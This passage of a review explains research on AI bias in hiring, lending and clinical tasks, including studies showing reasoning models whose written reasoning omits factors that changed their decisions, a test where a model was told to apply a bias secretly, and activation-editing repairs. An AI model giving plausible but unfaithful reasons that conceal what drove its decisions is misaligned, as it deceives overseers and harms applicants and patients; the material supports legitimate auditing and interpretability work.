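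### Reasoning models and planted hints

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, mention such cues more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence, as judged by a second model.

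| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square that marks the right answer in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |

When the user simply objected and asked "Are you sure?", no model's reasoning acknowledged this influence more than a few times in a hundred.

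Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The share in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on how acknowledgments are identified. Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 68.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's cases, which ranked the model seventh, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models found one in 98.9%, which ranked it first.

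Someone who sees only a model's final answer would miss many of its acknowledgments of the hint. In a rough keyword count by Young, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only 28.6% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the same pattern in 10,506 cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them and only in the answer in 0.5%.

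A planted hint is also easier to acknowledge than a social bias. The model can weigh a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is D" as evidence, but a first name on a résumé isn't evidence for anything. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Would this change your answer?* that tests with hints may overstate how well models explain themselves in general. They cite a method that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

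Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a model helps predict its behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and measured how often each one occurred after an edit to the prompt. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The researchers did not let the agent edit the prompt itself, because it could then have observed the answer. Three tools that describe a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. Few of these behaviours concerned social groups, so the result is only weak evidence about bias in particular.

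### How to search for a bias the reasoning omits

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search around such edits. They look for unverbalized biases, factors that shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. The models had to decide whether to interview a job candidate (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 invented applications) or admit a student (1,500 invented applications). The search works as follows:

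1. An algorithm sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 texts, but none of the tested model's answers, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased person, such as gender or writing style.
2. For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or removes it. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 of these pairs, and the concept stays in only if at least 75% of them change little else.
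3. The tested model decides on the original applications. GPT-5-mini checks the reasoning and drops any concept that more than 30% of the responses cite as a reason.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of 200 applications, then on more at each further stage. If its reasoning cites the concept in more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped, the concept drops out.
5. A statistical test determines whether the flips favour one version.

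The second step removed 42% of the concepts. Résumé length failed, for example, because the shortened résumés also lost achievements.

The fifth step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair with the same decision in both versions. Suppose the researchers give 1,336 résumés a woman's name in one version and a man's name in the other. The model accepts 60 candidates only with the woman's name and 25 only with the man's. If the name made no difference, the flips should go both ways about equally often. The test statistic is

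$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-25)^2}{60+25} = \frac{1225}{85} \approx 14.4$$

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.015% of the time (p = 0.00015). The effect is (60 − 25) / 1,336, or 2.6 percentage points in favour of women.

Arcuschin and colleagues correct for the number of tests by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, the threshold is 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the invented result passes.

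Checking the results after every stage would also produce more false alarms, so the early thresholds are stricter. If $\alpha'$ is the corrected threshold and $t$ the share of applications used so far, a concept passes early only if its p-value is below

$$\alpha_t = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha'/2}$ is the normal value that leaves a probability of $\alpha'/2$ above it. Halfway through the example, the threshold is about 0.000003. If the flips stood at 30 to 12 by then, the p-value would be 0.005 and testing would continue. The search also abandons a concept once its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, the two rules save about a third of the cost.

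McNemar's test suits language models because their answers vary from run to run, and random flips should roughly cancel out. But real effects can cancel out too, so the test could miss an effect like the one in Young and Matthews' triage study, where swapping the patient's gender moved Nemotron 3 Super's ratings up and down about equally often.

### What the search found

All seven models had biases that were missing from their written reasoning, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The table gives some examples. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

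| Task and model | Favoured version | Effect (points) | Flipped responses that cite the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
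| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, but approved the other after reasoning that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model treated this as a sign of possible fraud when the applicant was "Caucasian" and as a strong income when he was "African American". The reasoning in these cases discusses real features of the applications, so a reader would find nothing obviously wrong with it.

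Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found by hand that models favoured some candidates by gender and race on the same résumés without mentioning either. The preferences for Spanish, formal writing and good English were new findings. To test whether the preference for Spanish extended to other languages, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models responded partly to the ethnicity they associated with Spanish, but none of these results was significant after correction.

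Every gender bias in the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task used only one software engineering job, so the direction of the bias might differ for other occupations.

The researchers calculated the published confidence intervals for the effects with a method for two unrelated groups, which ignores that each application appears in both versions. This can explain why a third of the intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. In the invented example, if the model accepted about half the candidates, that method would give a range from about −1.2 to 6.4 points. A calculation that uses the pairing gives 1.3 to 4.0.

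### Most of the candidate factors did appear in the reasoning

The biases in the table are a small part of what the search examined. The following figures combine results for the six models other than Grok and count each concept once per model.

| Task | Concepts tested | Cited in the reasoning | No significant effect | Unverbalized bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 540 | 354 (66%) | 165 (31%) | 21 (4%) |
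| Loans | 912 | 773 (85%) | 122 (13%) | 17 (2%) |
| Admissions | 474 | 427 (90%) | 36 (8%) | 11 (2%) |

Overall, the search excluded about four in five concepts because the model cited them. Some of these had much larger effects than any unverbalized bias. Moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model cited location in every flipped response. In a follow-up test, good English raised acceptance for a job by 21.5 points, and 79% of the responses cited it, but the model almost never mentioned it in loan decisions. Someone who read the reasoning would have noticed some of the strongest influences, though not all the weaker ones.

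These figures don't show that models' written reasoning usually reveals social bias. Many of the cited concepts are ordinary criteria, such as seniority. More than half of the exclusions also happened in the third step, before anyone had tested whether the concept affected decisions.

The definition of "cited" is also broad, since it includes reasoning that dismisses a factor as irrelevant. If a model wrote that religion played no part and then decided differently because of it, the search would count the bias as verbalized and exclude it, even though that explanation is more misleading than not mentioning religion at all. This matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned demographic factors far more than the other models. In admissions, it wrote that an applicant with a probable minority background "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it sometimes noted the applicant's background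 and called it irrelevant. The search found no unverbalized bias in Grok's admissions decisions, but those decisions could still be biased.

Arcuschin and colleagues also checked whether reasoning models mention such factors more often. On the loan task, they compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard chat model built on the same base. For both models, the search excluded 97% of the significant concepts because the models cited them, and it found three unverbalized biases in each. The large advantage for reasoning models that Chua and Evans measured with planted cues did not appear here, although the comparison covers only one pair of models on one task.

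### How far to trust the search

The search depends on other language models at almost every step. GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators on 84% of 100 test cases about whether the reasoning cited a concept. Its errors were more often marking a concept as cited when it wasn't, which would hide real biases. Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias secretly in 40 configurations. The search found 34 of these biases and missed the other six because the judge model marked them as mentioned in the reasoning.

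The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but moving it to 20% or 40% would reclassify only about one in twenty concepts, because most appear in the reasoning either very often or hardly ever.

The quality of the edits is a bigger concern. In the example about religion, the applicant is a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, and a model may react to the unusual combination rather than to the religion. GPT-5.2's ratings of the edits came within one point of a human's in 80% of cases, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale.

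The search can also find only the biases that o3 proposes. Using o3 reduces the problem of unsuspected bias, since nobody has to write the list by hand, but doesn't eliminate it. The results also vary between runs. In five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time but a preference for minority applicants only twice.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, so their search doesn't determine which shifts in a model's decisions are unfair. For example, a preference for formal writing might be defensible when hiring for some jobs but not in a loan decision.

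As with the hate speech classifiers, comparing the model's decisions on edited texts reveals the bias, while reading its reasoning shows only whether the model disclosed it.

### Does asking for a rationale change the decision?

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if having to write it made a model decide more fairly. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Changes, Big Impact* with 18 models and anonymised résumés from Singapore. They wrote one résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, without changing the qualifications.

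The models could easily identify the groups. Gemini 3 Flash recognised ethnicity with an F1 score of 0.97 when the résumé listed languages, but only 0.13 without any of the added details. For gender, it relied mostly on activities and hobbies. Removing names therefore does little to anonymise a résumé that includes such details.

In one test, the models compared each résumé with a version that lacked the added details. In the other, they scored each résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The models made each decision with and without first writing a two- or three-sentence rationale. The table shows the average gap between the most and least successful groups.

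| Test | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Separate scores | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

The gap grew slightly in both tests, but some models became fairer and others less fair, and none of the study's significance tests found a consistent direction. Tan and colleagues suggest that rationales may amplify bias in some models. The averages are too close to establish that, but they also provide no evidence that rationales reduce bias. Rajwal and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made some models fairer and others less fair.

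Résumés did best overall when they suggested that the applicant was a Chinese man, and tended to rank near the bottom when they suggested an Indian or Malay woman. Arcuschin and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern, with models favouring women and minorities. The two studies used different models, countries and signals of group membership, so we can't tell which of these differences matters. A result from one hiring test may not even predict the direction of bias in another.

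## Résumé screening: editing race and gender inside the model

If a hiring model favours some applicants and its written reasoning doesn't reveal this, a developer can try to correct the bias by editing the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found where models that screen résumés represent race and gender in their activations. They neutralised both representations while the models read each résumé, then checked whether the gaps between groups closed.

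### Gaps that appeared with realistic details

The researchers took 120 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. In most tests, they left out nine very long résumés. The model decided whether to interview the candidate, and every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was several paragraphs on fair hiring.

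The eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, treated the groups almost equally when the prompt contained little other information. The researchers then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points on average over the four instructions, and 15 points with a single instruction. Whenever the added details produced a substantial gap, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

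Karvonen and Marks tested whether text from Meta's careers page, which praises diverse backgrounds, caused the gaps. When they deleted those passages, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed gaps of similar size.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. With Meta's description in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews at a rate 8.4 percentage points higher than white candidates when it answered only yes or no. The gap almost vanished when the model first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, but returned to about 7 points when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. A company that tested only the prompt with reasoning and no 10% limit would have thought the model fair.

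Reading the model's reasoning did not reveal its bias. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's identity. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender for any of the 63, which makes this another case of unverbalized bias. One of these résumés describes a military IT specialist with an engineering degree. The stated reason for interviewing the candidate under the name Tamika Williams was transferable skills, but the same résumé was rejected under the name Todd Baker for too little experience of modern technology companies.

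### Moving activations to the midpoint

The repair needs access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four models whose weights anyone can download. They used a method called affine concept editing, which works as follows for race:

1. Run the model on short invented texts about decisions such as hiring or lending, in versions about Black and white people. At each layer, average the activations for each group. This gives two lists of numbers, $r_+$ and $r_-$.
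2. Subtract one list from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that numbers that vary a lot in any text don't dominate. Rescale the result to length one. This is the concept direction:

$$u = \frac{(r_+ - r_-)/\sigma}{\lVert (r_+ - r_-)/\sigma \rVert}$$

3. Project both group averages onto the direction and take the midpoint:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right)$$

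4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation $v$ along the direction until its projection equals the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

In an invented example, the group averages project to 2.0 and −1.0, so the midpoint is 0.5. The edit shifts an activation that projects to 1.8 by −1.3 and one that projects to −0.7 by +1.2. Both end up at 0.5, so they no longer differ along this line. The rest of each activation stays the same.

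The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every layer and every token. A simpler method, ablation, sets the projection to zero, which can push activations far outside their usual range. For example, if the group averages were 12 and 9, the midpoint would be 10.5, but a projection of zero would be rare. In early trials, ablation worked on two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

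### Smaller gaps, but different interview rates

The table shows the gaps in interview rates with Meta's description, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means that Black or female candidates had the higher interview rate. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap: before, after | Gender gap: before, after | MMLU |
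|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 6.8, 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 2.6, 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 0.3, −0.5 | −0.5 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1% and always under 2.5%. This is true of the averages across four instructions, but results for single instructions varied more. With one instruction, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, it turned a 0.5-point preference for women into a 3.2-point preference for men. With only 111 résumés, some of this variation may be chance, but it matters because a company would use only one instruction.

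The edit also changed how many candidates the models selected for interviews. Gemma-3 12B's selection rate rose from 48% for white candidates and 59% for Black candidates to 67% for both. Mistral's fell from 34% and 46% to 33% for both, so its gap closed mostly because it selected fewer Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B, because raising the white rate to the Black rate would have brought both groups to 59%. A company with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust the selection and then measure the gap again.

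In a further test, of proxies for race, the researchers removed the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly white students. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, Mistral favoured the other two colleges by 1.0 points and Gemma-3 12B favoured them by 2.1. The edit used directions derived from texts that signalled race through names, so its effect here suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges also signal prestige and region.

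The best argument for editing the model instead of the résumé is that an applicant's college can reveal race or gender even after the name is deleted, and deleting the college would also remove a qualification.

Comparing outputs revealed the bias, and the internals helped with the repair. Karvonen and Marks also explored whether internals could be used to predict bias. Using sparse autoencoders, they estimated which internal features most affected the yes-or-no decision in simple tests. Models in which more of these features concerned race or gender seemed to show larger gaps later, in realistic tests. But they drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and the approach did not reliably predict which instructions would fail.

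### What linear erasure guarantees

Researchers had tried for years to erase information about groups from embeddings, but removing a single gender direction from word embeddings had left much of the gender information behind. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the removal in *Null It Out* (2020). Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works like the repeated deletion in Agmon and colleagues' study. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. After 35 rounds on GloVe word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

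Each round also deletes some useful information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single deletion along the line between the two groups' averages gave comparable protection and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one deletion can be enough. They proved that, under the usual measures of error, no linear classifier can predict a person's group better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding, so if those averages match, every group gets the same average score.

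LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average embedding, and $W$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part related to the group, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from $x$.

Karvonen and Marks' edit is closely related to LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept direction is a special case of LEACE when activations have an average of zero, equal variance and no correlations, but real activations don't meet these conditions. Karvonen and Marks also scale the direction but subtract it from unscaled activations, so under their formula the group averages can still differ a little after the edit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their method, and the evidence for the method comes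 from its results on résumés.

### What it leaves open

Bias can survive even perfect linear erasure, partly because a nonlinear classifier may still identify the group. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a small neural network recovered the words' gender association with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds. Language models are also nonlinear, so their later layers might recover the group too.

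Equal averages across a whole dataset can also hide differences within parts of it. Suppose 80% of the men in a dataset are engineers and 20% are nurses, and the reverse is true of the women. After erasure, the embeddings have these invented scores along one line:

| | Engineers | Nurses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.2 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| Women | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Men and women have the same average score overall, but among engineers the women score much higher than the men. A company hiring engineers sees mostly engineers, so the equal overall averages are of little use to it.

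He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the group is associated with the task. Any edit that hides the group from linear classifiers both overall and within each task category also destroys all linear information about the task. They tested LEACE on embeddings of chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After erasure, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative equalises the averages within each diagnosis, but the diagnosis can still be used to predict who has a tube.

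The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the edit. It doesn't ensure fair decisions either, because two groups can have the same average score but different shares above a cut-off.

Belrose and colleagues used BERT embeddings of short biographies to predict each person's profession. Erasing gender from the embeddings cut the typical gap in recall between men and women from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 15.8 points. The new classifier apparently relied on other information that differed between men and women in the same profession.

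### A race representation that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, which appeared two months before Karvonen and Marks's paper. The models made decisions about invented university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants, and Llama mostly favoured Asian and Latino ones, so the bias was in a different direction than in the larger models.

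Nguyen and Tan measured bias by giving the same qualifications to all four groups and taking the standard deviation of the decisions, counting rejection as 0 and acceptance as 1. They multiplied this by 100 and averaged it over applicants, which gives a score from 0 to 50.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find how the model represents race. The method runs the model on two applicants, then searches for a part of the activation that, when copied from one run into the other, has the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names. In Gemma, this part had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and copying it gave the expected decision up to 85% of the time.

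Replacing each applicant's values in this part with the average over all applicants reduced Gemma's bias from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Deleting the part reduced bias further in admissions but made the model reject every applicant in hiring. On Llama, averaging reduced bias by about a third in admissions and failed in hiring.

The representation of race found for admissions also worked for hiring, where editing it cut Gemma's bias from 7.3 to 2.7. But the edit failed when the researchers listed the applicant's details as bullet points instead of sentences, and the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to under 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the representation reduced the bias, but only slightly more than replacing the whole layer's activations with an average.

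Karvonen and Marks took their directions from short invented texts, and the directions also worked on long résumés. They used models four to thirteen times as large as the other study's and edited one direction per attribute at every layer instead of hundreds of dimensions at one layer. Neither study tested which of these differences matters, so a developer can't assume that a direction will work on a new model or prompt.

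### Which groups do hiring models favour?

The direction of bias has changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications identical except for names that suggested a Black or white candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often and men 1.9 points more often. None of the later models significantly favoured white candidates or men. Most favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

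Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. However, their prompts included neither a description of company culture nor a demand for the top 10%. The gaps in Karvonen and Marks' study appeared when prompts included these details, so the result for GPT-5.4 mini might not hold with a more realistic prompt.

The preference for women also appears in Japanese. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them in Japanese. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The effect was significant in four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not in Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold most management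 positions in Japan.

The bias a model shows can depend on what it is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but most offered women lower pay, which an audit of interview decisions alone would have missed. The largest pay gap was 11 cents on the dollar, for Mistral in consulting, and the overall gap was under 3 cents.

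The wording of the advertisement matters too. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six small models recommended jobs less strongly to women when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". They also gave lower scores to candidates who were not white when the advertisement asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit". The first result partly reflects the jobs, because the advertisements with those words were for posts such as sales strategist and the others were for posts such as patient care coordinator, but the job titles were the same in the second comparison. The study gave the candidate's race or gender as an explicit label, which may affect the models differently from a name.

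*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest models in these studies, on 572 CVs. The models rated each CV on seven fixed criteria, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Neither model showed a significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin, and the estimated differences in score were at most a third of a point.

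But, as in the medical swap tests, answers varied from run to run. When the researchers repeated the test on identical CVs, about 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlists of five dropped out, as did 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adding a name or a demographic label caused changes of a similar size in Luna and smaller ones in Sol. This noise could hide small biases. An applicant who misses the shortlist by chance also has reason to complain, even if this happens equally often in every group.

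### Instructions, redaction and the limits of editing

The simplest alternative to editing a model is to tell it to be fair, but the hiring studies give little evidence that this works. When Nguyen and Tan added a sentence telling Gemma not to discriminate, its bias score in hiring rose from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other wordings made the model reject everyone, which brings the score to zero but makes the model useless. In the Japanese study, telling the model to ignore the candidate's name and gender had no significant effect overall. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to give reasons or to uphold diversity and fairness, and neither request reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models less likely to hire any candidate.

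Removing the name worked much better in the Japanese study, where it eliminated almost the whole effect. As in the triage study, the test was easy to pass because removing the name made the two versions identical. GPT-4o also refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name. When the name is the only clue to gender in a résumé, redaction is still easier than editing activations, and it works with any model. Editing has an advantage when other details reveal the group, as in the college test.

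However, employers who use closed models can't edit them and depend on the developer to do it. Someone must also name the groups before the method can be used. It could have removed the preferences for fluent Spanish or formal writing that Arcuschin and colleagues found only if someone had already suspected them and collected texts to compute a direction.

Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders. Their edit moves the model's representation of every candidate, including those who are neither Black nor white, to the midpoint between those two races. They did not measure how this affects Asian or Latino applicants. They suggest that future work could edit several dimensions together to cover more groups.

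Their tests also differed from real hiring. The résumés all came from IT, most prompts had no detailed job description, and no one recorded which candidates deserved an interview. The study shows that the edited models treated groups more equally, but not that they chose good candidates. The 2026 hiring studies tested only the behaviour of newer models and did not repeat the internal edit, so it is unclear whether the edit would work on those models.

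## Looking inside clinical language models for gender and race

Karvonen and Marks closed most of the gaps in their hiring models by editing how the models represented race and gender. Clinical text is harder because a patient's sex or ancestry can matter to a diagnosis, and a hospital note mixes these facts with hundreds of others. An edit that removes bias may therefore also remove medical evidence.

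Two studies by overlapping teams looked for gender and race inside models that read and write clinical text. The first copied activations from one run of a model into another, and the second split activations into separate features. Both relied partly on the simpler test of asking a model to invent a patient.

### Asking a model to invent a patient

Medical schools teach with short patient stories, which language models can write. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 stories for each of 18 diagnoses and compared the patients' race and gender with US figures.

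GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but 97% of GPT-4's stories about it described a Black patient and 81% described a Black woman. For diseases that are about equally common in both sexes, such as colon cancer, GPT-4 wrote about men more often. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* found that GPT-4 also overrepresented men in 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions.

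A model that writes a skewed set of patient stories may not be biased in its diagnoses. Each story comes from a separate request, so a model that always describes the most typical patient will write only about women even if it has learned that just 60% of the patients are women.

In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) told five newer models to follow the US figures and avoid stereotypes. All five still deviated significantly on all ten diseases tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated most in its stories, but Grok 3 had the most significant differences between racial groups when the models ranked possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 had none, although its stories were also skewed.

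Zack and colleagues also tested diagnoses directly, by swapping the patient's race and gender in 19 teaching cases. The swap significantly changed how GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven of them. In one, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time for white men, but only 84% of the time for Black men and 64% for Hispanic and Asian men. The rest of the time, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. This bias could affect a patient's care, and the researchers found it without access to the model's internals.

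### Copying gender from one run into another

Activation patching tests where in a model a piece of information sits. To test for gender, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on a text about a man and save the activations at one layer.
2. Run it on the same text about a woman, but overwrite that layer's activations with the saved ones.
3. See how far the output moves towards the answer for the man.

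If $y_m$ and $y_w$ are the ordinary outputs for the man and the woman, and $y_p$ is the output after patching, the share of the difference that the patch carries over is

$$\frac{y_p - y_w}{y_m - y_w}$$

In an invented example, a model gives the woman a 0.60 probability of being at risk of depression and the man 0.40. Patching one layer in the woman's run lowers her probability to 0.45, which closes 75% of the gap. Patching another layer lowers it only to 0.59, which closes 5%. The first layer evidently carries most of the gender information that affects the answer.

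*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three models with downloadable weights. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes each token separately. Gender was concentrated in the MLPs of the middle layers, and patching it reliably changed the patient's gender in a generated story. It also changed predictions that correlate with gender, such as a patient's risk of depression. Race was more spread out, and patching could change it only to a degree.

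For the depression question, changing "Ms. Sarah Johnson" to "Mr. John Smith" in the prompt would also show whether gender affects the answer. Patching also shows where in the model this effect arises, which is useful to someone who wants to edit the model. It also works when the prompt has no gender word to swap. For example, a researcher can patch "male" into a request for a story about a patient with multiple sclerosis and see how the story changes.

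A successful patch can mislead, however. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case from earlier work in which the patched direction combined two components. One varied with the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The patch passed the signal from the first to the second and changed the answer through a route that the model did not otherwise use. Conversely, if a model carries the same information along several routes, blocking one may change nothing, even though the model normally uses it.

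### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

Patching can test for gender only if a researcher already thinks to look for it. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small separate network, is supposed to list the concepts in an activation without being told what to find.

An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$. Each number is the strength of one latent, and most of them are zero for any given token. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active latents:

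$$\hat h = b + Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1.3, 1.7), and $b$ is zero. The autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly with the first two, at strengths 1.3 and 1.7, or approximately with only the third, at strength 2, which gives (1.2, 1.6) and a squared error of 0.02. If the penalty is 0.1 per active latent, the squared error plus penalty is 0.20 for the exact version and 0.12 for the approximate one, so training favours the single latent. Researchers hope the penalty produces latents that each correspond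 to one concept a person can recognise.

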